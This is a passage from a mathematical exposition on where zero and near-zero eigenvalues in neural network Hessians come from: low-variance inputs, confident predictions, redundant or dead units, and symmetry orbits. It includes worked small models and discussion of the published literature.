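Now let x₂ have mean zero and variance s² in the three-parameter model, and let it be uncorrelated with x₁. The target is still x₁. The loss becomes

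L = ½(aw₁ − 1)² + ½s²a²w₂².

The exact fits now require w₂ = 0 as well as aw₁ = 1. At any of them the Hessian is

| | a | w₁ | w₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| **a** | w₁² | 1 | 0 |
| **w₁** | 1 | a² | 0 |
| **w₂** | 0 | 0 | a²s² |

and its eigenvalues are

a² + w₁², a²s² and 0.

The eigenvalue along w₂ is now a²s² instead of zero. The remaining zero eigenvalue, whose eigenvector is the rescaling generator (−a, w₁, 0) at w₂ = 0, stays zero for every value of s.

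For a finite training set, the number of zeros depends on which inputs it contains. At a = w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 0, with s > 0, some cases are:

| Training inputs | nC | Zeros forced by the sample-count bound | Actual zeros |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 1,000 inputs with x₂ = 0 | 1,000 | 0 | 2 |
| (1, s) | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| (1, s) and (1, −s) | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 1,000 inputs that vary independently in x₁ and x₂ | 1,000 | 0 | 1 |

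With the single input (1, s), a change in w₁ can cancel a change in w₂, even though the feature x₂ is nonzero. Adding the input (1, −s) rules this out. The same cancellation is possible for any number of examples if x₂ is always the same multiple of x₁. Otherwise, variance in x₂ removes the zero eigenvalue.

### Low variance gives small eigenvalues

vᵀGv is an average of squares, so a single training input with x₂ ≠ 0 makes the curvature along w₂ positive. This curvature equals a²s², but it is small if x₂ barely varies.

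This extends to larger networks. Suppose that (u·x)² averages at most s² for every unit vector u in some k-dimensional space of input directions. We can change the incoming weights of each of the h₁ first-layer units within this space, which gives h₁k directions in parameter space. A step along one of them changes the output in proportion to two things: how far the units' inputs move, and how strongly the output responds to them. If the gradient of the output with respect to the units' inputs has length at most b on the training set, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

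vᵀGv ≤ b²s²

for every unit vector v in this h₁k-dimensional space. By the min–max theorem, which relates a matrix's eigenvalues to its curvature on subspaces, G then has at least h₁k eigenvalues no larger than b²s². In the three-parameter model b is |a|, and the curvature along w₂ reaches the limit exactly.

The size of such an eigenvalue depends on the parameter values as well as the data. With s = 0.01 and a = w₁ = 1, it is 0.0001. Changing the parameters to a = 100 and w₁ = 0.01 leaves the model's function the same but raises the eigenvalue to 1.

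At a = w₁ = 1 and s = 0.01, raising w₂ from 0 to 5 increases the loss by only 0.00125 but changes the output on the input (1, 1) from 1 to 6. Directions like this one therefore matter for predictive uncertainty even when their eigenvalues are not exactly zero. More examples reduce that uncertainty, because the curvature of the summed loss along w₂ grows as n·a²s², but if s is zero, the curvature is zero for every n.

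### Spectra of inputs and spectra of Hessians

The link between input variance and curvature is exact for a single linear unit. Le Cun, Kanter and Solla wrote the unit's squared loss as a quadratic function of the weights whose matrix is the covariance matrix of the inputs. Their *Eigenvalues of covariance matrices* (1991) derived the eigenvalue distribution for a simple network and used it to calculate the learning time.

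Real inputs have very uneven variances. Yang, Mao and Chaudhari (2022), in *Does the Data Induce Capacity Control in Deep Learning?*, found that in typical classification data sets the eigenvalues of the input correlation matrix drop sharply at first, and then many small ones spread evenly on a logarithmic scale over an exponentially large range. They call this spectrum sloppy, and found the same pattern in the Hessian and the Fisher information matrix of networks trained on these data. Networks trained on atypical data sets without sloppy inputs did not show it. This comparison is better evidence that sloppy inputs cause the pattern than the resemblance alone, although atypical data sets may differ from ordinary ones in other ways.

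Yang and colleagues also proved that the eigenvalues of each layer's block of the Fisher matrix are no larger than those of the uncentred covariance of the activations entering that layer, with each repeated once per unit, up to a factor that depends on the weights of later layers. Because the full Fisher matrix is symmetric, it has at least as many eigenvalues below any threshold as each of these diagonal blocks. Their other theorem bounds the traces of the Fisher matrix and the Hessian by the total variance of the inputs times a factor that depends on the weights, which limits the sum of the eigenvalues but not how quickly they decay.

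The layer bound leaves open whether low variance survives a nonlinear layer. In *Power-Law Spectrum of the Random Feature Model*, Paquette, Xiao and Zhu (2026) studied Gaussian inputs whose jth covariance eigenvalue decays as j^(−α), with α > 1. They found that after a random linear map and a polynomial activation, the eigenvalues of the feature covariance decay with the same exponent α, apart from a logarithmic correction that depends on the polynomial's degree. Under squared loss, the Hessian block of a linear output layer is this covariance, repeated for each output, so its eigenvalues decay in the same way. The result is for random weights, and training could change the features.

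Mao, Griniasty and colleagues (2025), in *An Analytical Characterization of Sloppiness in Neural Networks*, found wide, roughly logarithmic spectra for CIFAR-10 pixels, text embeddings and sound spectrograms. Their linear regression model has fewer examples than weights (n < d), so d − n of the Hessian's eigenvalues are exactly zero. The ith largest of the n positive eigenvalues is e^(−(i−1)c), so the later ones can be extremely small. With c = 0.1, the 200th is about 2 × 10⁻⁹ times the largest. This is below the rounding error of single-precision arithmetic, so a numerical routine using that precision could not reliably distinguish it from the exact zeros.

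Mao and colleagues point out that the Fisher eigenvalues can decay geometrically even when the input is a single number, so a decaying Hessian spectrum does not prove that the inputs are sloppy. If a function's Taylor series converges well beyond the interval that contains the data, its higher coefficients shrink geometrically, and the parameters affect the output mainly through the first few coefficients. This may explain a small experiment in JuliaHub's *The Mathematical Structure of DNN Hessians*, which fitted tanh networks to sin(πx) at evenly spaced points between 0 and 1. The number of Hessian eigenvalues above one millionth of the largest equalled the number of points at first, but stopped growing once there were about six points.

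Exact formulas for the nonzero eigenvalues require much stronger assumptions. *How the Hessian-Spectrum of Neural Networks Depends on Data* (Singh, Monzio Compagnoni and Orvieto, 2026) studies linear networks with one hidden layer and squared loss. It shows that G's eigenvalues are at most the largest input variance times the sum of two squared singular values, one from each weight matrix. Equality holds if the inputs vary equally in all directions, which rules out the low-variance directions. For networks trained on raw inputs instead, the paper's predictions of the largest eigenvalue failed.

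Their count of nonzero eigenvalues is also too low for networks with a narrow hidden layer. By their count, the three-parameter model has at most one, but at s = 1 it has two, a² + w₁² and a². The second arises because the incoming weights have a singular value of zero, and adding a² to it gives a nonzero eigenvalue.

Low input variance explains only some of the flat directions in a trained network. In a linear version of the CIFAR-10 network, which Kühn and Rosenow use for comparison, 26,748 null directions come from low-variance inputs and 383,232 from the architecture.

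### Confident predictions

With cross-entropy, curvature can also become small when the data constrain the outputs well. For two classes, let f be the score in favour of one class and π the predicted probability of the correct class. The second derivative of the loss with respect to f is

π(1 − π),

and each example's contribution to G contains this factor. It is 0.25 at π = 0.5 and about 0.0001 at π = 0.9999, so the confident example contributes 2,500 times less curvature for the same Jacobian. With more classes, Bᵢ is diag(π) − ππᵀ, where π is now the vector of predicted probabilities. None of its eigenvalues exceeds 2(1 − π_max), where π_max is the largest of these probabilities. Under squared loss Bᵢ is the identity matrix, so this effect does not occur.

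To see it in the three-parameter model, let x₁ be 1 or −1, let its sign be the class and use the logistic loss. At w₂ = 0, the probability of the correct class is 1/(1 + e^(−aw₁)) on every training input, and the eigenvalues of G are

π(1 − π)(a² + w₁²), π(1 − π)a²s² and 0.

As a and w₁ grow from 1 to 3, the largest eigenvalue of JᵀJ/n, which leaves out the loss, rises from 2 to 18, while the largest eigenvalue of G falls from about 0.39 to 0.0022. The model's output becomes more sensitive to the parameters, but the loss becomes less sensitive to the output. The residual term R also shrinks, because its nonzero entries are −(1 − π). When the model is confidently wrong, however, Bᵢ is small but ℓ′ is not, so R can remain large.

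The factor π(1 − π) is positive for any finite score, so confidence alone never lowers the rank of G in exact arithmetic. Kühn and Rosenow therefore distinguish the loss of curvature at high confidence from the exact loss of one output dimension that softmax causes at every level of confidence. On a computer the difference can disappear, because in single precision π rounds to exactly 1 once the score exceeds about 18, and a routine that multiplies π by 1 − π then returns zero.

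*Optimization and variability can coexist* describes a network that learned to classify its training data perfectly. During training, its Hessian had fewer moderate eigenvalues and a growing tail of small ones. Growing confidence would have this effect, although changes in the Jacobian could also contribute. Yang and colleagues found that the Jacobian of the class scores also had a sloppy spectrum in a residual network trained on CIFAR-10. That Jacobian does not contain the factor Bᵢ, so confidence cannot be the only reason for the small eigenvalues in that network.

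## Zero eigenvalues from redundant units

Redundancy directions are null directions that arise when a network has more hidden units than it needs for the function it computes, for example because one unit is a copy of another. A step along such a direction does not change the output on any input to first order, so the zero eigenvalue does not come from the data, and more data cannot remove it. It does not come from a symmetry either, because the direction is not tangent to the orbit of any symmetry of the architecture. The null direction usually disappears once the unit stops being redundant.

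The simplest cases need only one hidden layer and one output. Let f(x) = Σ aⱼσ(wⱼ·x), where σ is the activation function and x includes a constant 1, so that wⱼ contains the unit's bias. If each unit has m incoming parameters, redundant units give the Gauss–Newton matrix G these null directions:

| Redundancy | Null directions | Number | Rescaling directions among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU unit that is never active | any change to its own parameters | m + 1 | 1 |
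| ReLU unit with outgoing weight zero | any change to its incoming parameters | m | 1 |
| Two smooth units with the same incoming weights | (1, −1) in the outgoing weights; (a₂u, −a₁u) in the incoming weights, for any u | m + 1 | 0 |
| Two ReLU units with the same incoming weights | the same, and rescaling | m + 2 | 2 |

The last two rows assume that a₁ and a₂ are nonzero. "Smooth" here means an activation such as tanh, which has no rescaling symmetry.

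### Units that contribute nothing

If a unit's outgoing weight a is zero, its incoming weights w can take any value without changing the function, so the loss is exactly flat along all m directions in w. For a ReLU unit, one of these directions is the rescaling generator, which reduces to (0, w) when a = 0. The other m − 1 directions are flat only while a = 0.

These directions always lie in the null space of G, but not always in that of the Hessian. Changing w alters how strongly the output responds to a, so the Hessian has mixed entries E[ℓ′σ′(w·x)x] between a and w. These entries vanish at an exact fit, where ℓ′ is zero, but may be nonzero at other critical points. Because the curvature along w is zero, any nonzero mixed entry gives the Hessian a negative eigenvalue. This happens at the saddle a = w₁ = 0 of the three-parameter model, where the mixed entry is −1.

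A unit with bias b, outgoing weight a and zero incoming weights adds the constant aσ(b) to the output. If the network has an output bias c, the unit is redundant, because c also adds a constant. Raising a by a small amount t and lowering c by tσ(b) leaves the function unchanged. Raising b by t and lowering c by taσ′(b) leaves it unchanged to first order.

A ReLU unit is dead if its pre-activation is negative on every input. Its output and the derivative of that output with respect to the incoming weights are then zero. On a finite training set, small enough changes to its m + 1 parameters leave the unit dead and the loss exactly constant, so the Hessian has m + 1 corresponding zero eigenvalues even away from critical points. The gradient with respect to these parameters is zero, so gradient descent on the training loss cannot revive the unit.

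A unit can be dead on the training inputs but active on others. In the first hidden layer, any unit with nonzero incoming weights becomes active if the input moves far enough in the direction of those weights. A dead first-layer unit therefore produces data-null directions rather than redundancy directions (apart from rescaling), unless the possible inputs are bounded, as pixel values are. In later layers, a unit can be dead on every possible input. Its inputs are ReLU outputs, which are never negative, so negative incoming weights and a negative bias are enough to keep it inactive.

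### Duplicated units

The analysis of duplicated units goes back to *Local Minima and Plateaus in Hierarchical Structures of Multilayer Perceptrons* (Fukumizu and Amari, 1999), which identifies the parameters at which a network with H hidden units computes a function that a network with H − 1 could also compute. For one hidden layer of tanh units, a theorem by Sussmann gives three possibilities: some unit has outgoing weight zero, some unit has incoming weights zero, or two units have the same incoming weights and bias up to sign. Fukumizu had proved that these are exactly the parameters at which the Fisher information matrix, which is G under squared loss, is singular. If the inputs vary freely, G therefore has a zero eigenvalue for such a network only if one of its units is redundant.

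Şimşek and colleagues (2021), in *Geometry of the Loss Landscape in Overparameterized Neural Networks*, describe the set of solutions for a network wider than its target function requires, mainly with one hidden layer, and the critical points that permutation symmetry creates. Sareen, Pedramfar and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Symmetry in Optimizing Overparameterized Networks*, extend this work to deeper networks. Without assumptions about the activation function, they allow only two ways of adding units without changing the network's function. The first is to copy a unit and divide its outgoing weights between the copies, and the second is to add a group of identical units whose outgoing weights sum to zero. ReLU permits another kind of split, because ReLU(w·x) equals ReLU(¼w·x) + ReLU(¾w·x). Two ReLU units are therefore redundant whenever their incoming weights are positive multiples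 of each other.

To find the null directions for two copies, write their joint output as

a₁σ(w₁·x) + a₂σ(w₂·x), with w₁ = w₂ = w.

The output's derivatives with respect to a₁ and a₂ are both σ(w·x), so raising one weight and lowering the other by the same amount leaves the output unchanged. This holds for steps of any size because the output depends only on the sum a₁ + a₂ when the incoming weights are equal. The derivatives with respect to w₁ and w₂ are a₁σ′(w·x)x and a₂σ′(w·x)x. Moving w₁ by a₂u and w₂ by −a₁u, where u is any m-dimensional vector, produces first-order changes that cancel.

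With C outputs, each copy has a vector of C outgoing weights, and shifting outgoing weight between the copies gives C flat directions. Changing the incoming weights gives further flat directions only if the effects cancel on every output, which requires the two outgoing vectors to be parallel. Two copies of a smooth unit with outgoing vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) therefore contribute only the two flat directions from shifting outgoing weight.

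If a₁ = a₂, a permutation symmetry also explains the zeros. Swapping the two units then leaves the parameters unchanged but reverses a step that moves the incoming weights apart by (u, −u). The step and its reverse therefore produce the same function, so the change in the output has no first-order term. Ziyin, Xu and Chuang (2024) use a general form of this argument in *Remove Symmetries to Control Model Expressivity and Improve Optimization*. A permutation has no generator, but it can still force zeros in G at a parameter setting that it leaves fixed. These directions are not tangent to any orbit, so they count as redundancy directions.

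By the same argument, gradient descent cannot separate units that start out identical. Ziyin and colleagues trained a ReLU network on handwritten digits after initializing a fraction of the hidden units as copies, and both stochastic gradient descent and Adam remained stuck. When they broke the symmetry with weight decay and a fixed random shift of the parameters, the initial fraction of copies no longer affected the result.

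### A zero eigenvalue without a flat direction

The shift in the outgoing weights is flat for steps of any size. The movement (a₂u, −a₁u) in the incoming weights is not. Take a step of size ε, so that the copies have incoming weights w + εa₂u and w − εa₁u. Expanding both terms to second order gives

a₁[σ + εa₂σ′(u·x) + ½ε²a₂²σ″(u·x)²] + a₂[σ − εa₁σ′(u·x) + ½ε²a₁²σ″(u·x)²],

where σ and its derivatives are taken at w·x. The terms in ε cancel, but those in ε² add up, and the output changes by

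½ε²σ″(w·x)(u·x)²·a₁a₂(a₁ + a₂).

At an exact fit under squared loss, the loss is half the mean square of this change:

L ≈ ⅛ε⁴·a₁²a₂²(a₁ + a₂)²·E[σ″(w·x)²(u·x)⁴].

It therefore rises with the fourth power of the step, and the second derivative at ε = 0 is zero.

For example, two tanh units with output weights a₁ = a₂ = ½ and incoming weights w₁ = w₂ = 1 reproduce the target tanh(x). Their output at x = 1 is about 0.7616. Moving the incoming weights to 1.1 and 0.9 lowers the output by about 0.0032, and moving them to 1.05 and 0.95 lowers it by about 0.0008. Halving the step therefore divides the squared error by 16, whereas at a minimum with positive curvature it would divide the loss by 4.

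The loss can rise as the fourth power of the step length along a straight line even when that line is tangent to a curve of constant loss. In the three-parameter model at a = w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 0, a straight step of ε along the rescaling generator (−1, 1, 0) changes the product aw₁ to 1 − ε² and raises the loss to ½ε⁴. The loss rises only because the step leaves the curved rescaling orbit, along which the loss is constant.

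For the duplicated units, a curved path can keep the fit exact only if a second-order adjustment of the parameters cancels the change in the output. Such an adjustment can change the output by any combination of the Jacobian's columns, which for the two tanh units are multiples of tanh(wx) and x·tanh′(wx). With enough different inputs, no combination of these can cancel the x²·tanh″(wx) term, so the loss rises as ε⁴ along every smooth path that leaves in this direction. No curve of exact fits is tangent to this direction, even though it is a null direction of the Hessian.

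The direction becomes flat when the factor a₁a₂(a₁ + a₂) is zero. If a₁ = 0, only the first unit's incoming weights move, and that unit has no effect on the output. If a₁ + a₂ = 0, both units move together and continue to cancel. For linear units, σ″ is zero, so these directions are always flat, as expected from the symmetries of a linear layer.

ReLU copies behave differently because σ″ is zero except where the pre-activation is zero. If no training input lies exactly on that boundary, a small enough step leaves the training loss unchanged. A step moves the two units' boundaries apart and changes the output only for inputs between them. With continuously distributed inputs, the fraction of inputs between the boundaries is proportional to |ε|, and the squared error on them is proportional to ε². The expected loss at an exact fit therefore generally rises as |ε|³, so its second derivative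 is still zero.

Sareen and colleagues describe all the null directions added by splitting a unit as flat. In their smallest example, a unit with one incoming and one outgoing weight becomes two units, and the Hessian grows from 2 × 2 with full rank to 4 × 4 with two zero eigenvalues. One zero corresponds to the shift in the outgoing weights. With a smooth activation function, the other corresponds to a direction that is not flat, because the loss rises as the fourth power of distance. Sareen and colleagues also trained a network with three hidden units to match one with two. They found two extra zeros, and the nonzero eigenvalues agreed with their prediction to within 0.2 per cent. The spectrum would be the same whether the extra directions were flat or of fourth order, but the difference affects the learning coefficient, a measure of model complexity in Bayesian statistics.

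It also slows training. If the loss is proportional to ε⁴, the gradient is proportional to ε³, so under gradient descent with a small learning rate, ε shrinks only as the inverse square root of training time, whereas with positive curvature it would shrink exponentially. In *Dynamics of learning in multilayer perceptrons near singularities*, Cousseau, Ozeki and Amari analysed training near such parameter settings when the target itself corresponds to a network with redundant units. They attribute the long plateaus seen in training to these singular regions.

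### Copies at an imperfect fit

If the fit is not exact, the second-order change in the output can alter the loss at second order through the residual term R. The curvature along (a₂u, −a₁u) is then

a₁a₂(a₁ + a₂)·E[ℓ′σ″(w·x)(u·x)²].

Fukumizu and Amari's Theorem 3 applies to a local minimum of the smaller network where the Hessian is positive definite. If one unit with outgoing weight A is split into two copies with outgoing weights λA and (1 − λ)A, varying λ traces a line in the larger parameter space. Every point on this line is a critical point, and the network computes the same function at all of them.

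Which of them are minima depends on the m × m matrix

A·Σ ℓ′σ″(w·x)xxᵀ,

summed over the training examples. If it is positive definite, the points with 0 < λ < 1 are local minima and the rest of the line consists of saddles. If it is negative definite, the two sets change places, apart from the points λ = 0 and λ = 1, which remain saddles. If it has eigenvalues of both signs, every point on the line is a saddle. Fukumizu and Amari argue that this arrangement causes plateaus. Noisy training can settle on the segment of minima, drift along it without changing the function, and escape only on reaching the saddles.

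The number of zeros therefore depends on how well the network fits the data. If the matrix is definite and λ is neither 0 nor 1, all m incoming directions have nonzero curvature, and only the shift in the outgoing weights has zero curvature. At an exact fit, every ℓ′ is zero, so the matrix is zero, Theorem 3 does not apply, and the same pair of copies adds m + 1 zeros instead of one.

### Layers that are always active

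A redundancy can also involve a whole layer. Consider a network with h inputs, two hidden layers of h ReLU units and one output:

f(x) = W₃σ(W₂σ(W₁x + b₁) + b₂) + b₃.

Arjevani calls this a three-layer network, counting layers of weights. Suppose that every entry of W₂ and b₂ is positive. The first hidden layer's outputs are never negative, so every unit in the second layer has a positive pre-activation on every input. The second ReLU then has no effect, and

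f(x) = W₃W₂σ(W₁x + b₁) + W₃b₂ + b₃.

W₂, b₂, W₃ and b₃ contain h² + 2h + 1 parameters, but the function depends on them only through the h entries of W₃W₂ and one constant. This leaves h² + h null directions, h of which come from rescaling the second layer's units. Rescaling the first layer's units adds another h null directions.

Arjevani's Theorem 27 gives the resulting null space of G, which holds for any data and any loss at almost every parameter setting with W₂ and b₂ positive. It calls flat directions that are not tangent to a symmetry orbit "transverse". In this network, the transverse directions are redundancy directions:

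| Type | Null directions of G | Number | h = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orbit | rescaling of the units in both hidden layers | 2h | 20 |
| Transverse | changes to W₂ with W₃δW₂ = 0 | h(h − 1) | 90 |
| Transverse | changes to b₂ with W₃δb₂ = 0 | h − 1 | 9 |
| Transverse | a change to b₂ along W₃, offset by b₃ | 1 | 1 |
| Total | | h(h + 2) | 120 |

With h = 10, the network has 231 parameters. G has at least 120 zero eigenvalues, 100 of them transverse, so its rank is at most 111. The remaining 111 dimensions correspond to the ten incoming weights and the bias of each first-layer unit, plus one constant. Limited data can add more zero eigenvalues but cannot remove any of the 120.

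The transverse directions come from the invertible-matrix symmetry of a linear layer, which here acts on W₂, b₂ and W₃. It preserves the function as long as the new weights and biases are positive, which they are for any matrix close enough to the identity. Moving a constant from b₂ to b₃ gives the remaining directions. When the weights and biases are not all positive, the matrix transformation generally changes the function, so it is not a symmetry of the architecture.

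Away from critical points, the Hessian keeps fewer of these zeros than G. Consider the h² − 1 directions that change W₂ and b₂ with W₃δW₂ = 0 and W₃δb₂ = 0. They leave the function unchanged, but they do change how the output responds to W₃. The Hessian can therefore map them to a nonzero vector in the W₃ coordinates. That vector is always perpendicular to W₃, so requiring it to vanish imposes at most h − 1 conditions, and h(h − 1) null directions remain. Theorem 27 gives this count for the full network and also treats two simpler versions:

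| Network | Parameters | Zeros of G | Zeros of the Hessian, critical point or not | All three for h = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No biases, output weights fixed at 1 | 2h² | h² | h(h − 1) | 200, 100, 90 |
| No biases | h(2h + 1) | h(h + 1) | (h − 1)² | 210, 110, 81 |
| With biases | (2h + 1)(h + 1) | h(h + 2) | h(h − 1) | 231, 120, 90 |

These are lower bounds. At an exact fit the Hessian equals G, so both have at least 120 zero eigenvalues for the full network with h = 10.

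The exact zeros depend on ReLU having slope exactly 1 for every positive input. If W₃δW₂ = 0, the effects of δW₂ on the second layer's units cancel in the output only if every unit has the same slope. GELU, a smooth alternative to ReLU, multiplies z by the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. Its slope varies with z, so it differs between units and inputs, and the cancellation fails. The slope approaches 1 as z grows, from about 1.012 at z = 3 to within about 7 × 10⁻⁶ of 1 at z = 5, so a layer with large pre-activations can still produce eigenvalues very close to zero.

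Arjevani compared ReLU and GELU at the same weights, in a network with two inputs, two outputs and hidden layers of five units. With ReLU, the number of zero eigenvalues was consistent with the bound that grows as h². With GELU, the transverse zeros disappeared, and only the zeros from the logit shift were still guaranteed.

The condition on W₂ and b₂ is very restrictive. For h = 10, if the signs of the 110 entries were random, they would all be positive with probability 2⁻¹¹⁰. But redundancy does not require the whole layer to be active. If r ≥ 1 units in the second layer are active on every possible input and the others are in general position, there are (h + 1)r − h redundancy directions. For h = 10, two such units give 12. If the units are active only on the training inputs, the same changes to their incoming weights can change the output on other inputs, and the directions are data-null.

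Dead units do not always increase the total number of zero eigenvalues. If one unit of an always-active second layer dies while at least one other stays active, all h + 2 of the dead unit's parameters become free, but the remaining active units lose h + 1 redundancy directions and one rescaling direction, so the total stays at h(h + 2). For a regression task whose target is the sum of ReLU(xᵢ) over the inputs, Arjevani found the same kernel dimension at global minima with no dead units as at those with 1 to h − 1 dead units.

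At some minima, orbit directions outnumber transverse directions. Arjevani's two-cluster example uses a network with two inputs, two outputs, two units in each hidden layer and no biases. At one family of global minima, the first-layer units compute ReLU(x₁ + x₂) and ReLU(−x₁ − x₂), so they are never active together. Each second-layer unit has a positive weight from one of them and a negative weight from the other. When the first-layer unit feeding the negative weight is active, the second-layer unit is off, so small changes to that weight don't affect the output. The two negative weights give two transverse zeros, while rescaling gives four zeros and the logit shift gives two. Symmetry therefore accounts for six of the eight zeros among the Hessian's 12 eigenvalues. Arjevani reports that Adam consistently converged to this family.

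## How the three sources divide the null space

Adding up the zeros from each source would count some of them twice. For example, the sample-count bound p − nC already includes any symmetry-induced zeros. Using three nested subspaces avoids this double counting.

### The chain and the count

Suppose that a network with p parameters fits its training data exactly under squared loss. Let

- O be the span of the generators of the network's explicit symmetries,
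- A be the set of directions v with ∇f(θ, x)·v = 0 for all inputs x,
- T be the set of directions v with ∇f(θ, x)·v = 0 for all training inputs x.

Then

O ⊆ A ⊆ T = ker H.

A symmetry of the function leaves the output unchanged on every input, so its generator lies in A. A is contained in T because the training inputs are a subset of all inputs. At an exact fit, the Hessian H equals the Gauss–Newton matrix G, whose null space is T.

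The rank of H is p − dim T. Splitting dim T at each step of the chain gives

p = rank H + dim O + (dim A − dim O) + (dim T − dim A).

The last three terms are the numbers of orbit, redundancy and data zeros.

*Functional dimension of feedforward ReLU neural networks* (Grigsby, Lindsey and colleagues, 2022) studies two of these quantities under other names. The functional dimension is p − dim A, the number of independent ways in which a small parameter change can alter the function. The batch functional dimension is the rank of the Jacobian on a finite set of inputs, so on the training set it is p − dim T. The number of data zeros is the functional dimension minus the batch functional dimension on the training set. The functional dimension is the largest batch functional dimension over all finite sets of inputs.

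Their first example has one input, two hidden ReLU units, a ReLU at the output and seven parameters. At one parameter setting, the function has two bends, two slopes and a vertical offset, so its functional dimension is 5. The other two dimensions come from rescaling the hidden units. At another setting, one hidden unit is active only where the output ReLU is off, so the function has one bend and one slope, and its functional dimension is 2. With enough training inputs, the counts for the two settings are 7 = 5 + 2 + 0 + 0 and 7 = 2 + 2 + 3 + 0. Grigsby and colleagues also find that parameter settings that compute the same function can have different functional dimensions.

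### A model with seven parameters

All three sources appear together if we add a ReLU unit to the three-parameter model:

f(x) = a(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂) + c·ReLU(u₁x₁ + u₂x₂ + b).

Take a = w₁ = c = 1, w₂ = u₁ = u₂ = 0 and b = −1. The new unit's pre-activation is −1 on every input, so the unit is dead and the model still fits the target x₁ exactly. As before, every training input has x₂ = 0. With the parameters in the order a, w₁, w₂, c, u₁, u₂, b, the seven dimensions divide as follows:

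| Part | Directions | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Positive curvature | (1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0) | 1 |
| Orbit | (−1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 0, −1, 0, 0, −1) | 2 |
| Redundancy | u₁ alone, u₂ alone and (0, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, −1) | 3 |
| Data | w₂ alone | 1 |

The Hessian has seven eigenvalues: one positive, two zeros from the rescaling symmetries of the two units, three further zeros from the dead unit, and one zero from the data (7 = 1 + 2 + 3 + 1). The dead unit adds three because none of its four parameters affects the output to first order, and its rescaling symmetry already accounts for one of those four dimensions. If x₂ varies in the training set, the data zero becomes a positive eigenvalue and the count is 7 = 2 + 2 + 3 + 0.

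### Why the data part needs an inner product

In this example, each null direction in the table clearly belongs to one source, but only because w₂ is zero. If w₂ = 5, the model still fits the training data and the null space is the same, but the linear unit's rescaling generator becomes (−1, 1, 5) in the coordinates a, w₁, w₂. It now combines the change in a and w₁ with a change in w₂, which the training data do not constrain, and most of its length lies along w₂.

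The direction (−1, 1, 0), which was the orbit direction at w₂ = 0, now changes the output by −5x₂ per unit and has become a data-null direction. The direction (0, 0, 1), which changes the output by x₂ per unit, is also data-null. But adding five times (0, 0, 1) to (−1, 1, 0) gives the orbit direction (−1, 1, 5), which leaves the function unchanged. The data-null directions therefore do not form a subspace.

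The model does determine the quotient T/A, in which two null directions count as the same if their difference lies in A. Here each element of T/A corresponds to one multiple of x₂ that a step adds to the output.

To represent the quotient with parameter directions, we need an inner product to define "perpendicular". With the standard inner product, the null direction perpendicular to (−1, 1, 5) is (−5, 5, −2). If squared changes in w₂ count m times as much as those in the other weights, it is (−5m, 5m, −2). This direction approaches the w₂ axis as m approaches zero, and (−1, 1, 0) as m becomes very large. Measuring w₂ in different units has the same effect as changing m. Depending on the inner product, the data part can be any line in the null plane except the orbit line.

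The redundancy part depends on the inner product in the same way, because it is the quotient A/O. The inner product does not affect O, A, T or any of the dimensions in the count. We can therefore say that one of the six zeros comes from the data without specifying an inner product, but we must specify one to say that 40 per cent of an eigenvector is data-null.

### What happens when the assumptions fail

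The relations O ⊆ A ⊆ T do not require a critical point or an exact fit. Under squared loss, T is the null space of the Gauss–Newton matrix G at every parameter setting, so the count always holds with the rank of G. It is the equality with ker H that can fail, as three settings of the seven-parameter model show. The dead unit and w₂ = 0 are the same in each:

| Setting | Rank of G | Orbit, redundancy and data zeros of G | Zeros of H |
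|---|---|---|---|
| a = w₁ = 1, exact fit | 1 | 2, 3, 1 | 6 |
| a = 2, w₁ = 1, not a critical point | 1 | 2, 3, 1 | 5 |
| a = w₁ = 0, saddle | 0 | 1, 6, 0 | 5 |

At a = 2, the null space of H still contains the dead unit's rescaling direction but no longer contains the linear unit's rescaling direction. At the saddle, R adds curvature along two of the six redundancy dimensions.

An imperfect fit can also produce zeros that come from none of the three sources. Consider a model with a single parameter t that outputs t on one training input and t² on another, with targets 0 and ½. Its loss is

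L = ¼t⁴ + 1/16.

At t = 0, G is ½ and R is −½, so they cancel and H is zero. T still contains no nonzero direction, because changing t changes the first training output to first order.

*Information Loss --> Basin flatness*, a post that relates flat minima to surfaces of parameter settings with identical outputs on the training set, claims that the Hessian and the Jacobian have equal rank at any local minimum. This example contradicts that claim, since at the minimum t = 0 the Hessian has rank 0 and the Jacobian has rank 1. In the discussion below the post, its author restricts the claim to global minima of a regression task, where the loss is zero. A commenter adds that for losses other than squared loss, H need not be a multiple of JᵀJ. At an exact fit the null space is still T, provided the loss has positive curvature in every output direction. The loss (f − y)⁴ lacks this curvature, so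 all p eigenvalues are zero at an exact fit, whatever the Jacobian is.

The post's main argument is that J can lose rank when two training inputs produce the same activations at some layer. Their output gradients are then identical for all parameters after that layer, which makes linear dependence among the gradients more likely. The resulting zeros are data zeros if other inputs would supply the missing independent gradients, and orbit or redundancy zeros if no input would.

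With softmax cross-entropy, we must define A and T using the predicted probabilities, because the generator of a logit shift would otherwise lie outside A. T is then still the null space of G, but H equals G only in the limit of a perfect fit. For an expected loss at a well-specified parameter setting, ker H = T if we define T using almost all inputs from the distribution instead of the training inputs.

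A non-smooth activation can prevent the Hessian from existing. If the dead unit's bias b is 0 instead of −1, its pre-activation is zero on every input. Raising b by t then increases the loss by ½c²t², while lowering b has no effect. The second derivative with respect to b is therefore c² from above and 0 from below.

Averaging the second derivatives of individual examples can give the wrong Hessian for an expected loss, even where that Hessian exists. Arjevani illustrates this with the average of ReLU(x − w) over a standard normal input x. For any fixed w, the second derivative with respect to w is zero at almost every x, so automatic differentiation returns zero. But the second derivative of the average is the normal density at w, about 0.40 at w = 0. The missing contributions belong to R and vanish at a well-specified point. At other points, automatic differentiation may give a zero eigenvalue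 that the Hessian of the expected loss does not have.

### Are redundancy directions local symmetries?

In some cases, redundancy directions are also symmetries, but only local ones. If f is smooth in the parameters and dim A is constant near θ, the parameter settings that compute the same function form a smooth surface there, with A as its tangent space. Every direction in A then generates a flow that preserves the function near θ. The matrix transformations of an always-active ReLU layer are an example. In these cases, orbit directions differ from redundancy directions only because they come from symmetries with a formula valid throughout parameter space.

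Other redundancy directions do not come from any symmetry, even a local one. The simplest example is f(x) = t³x at t = 0, where the output's derivative with respect to t is zero on every input, but any two values of t give different functions. Another example is moving the incoming weights of two identical tanh units apart.

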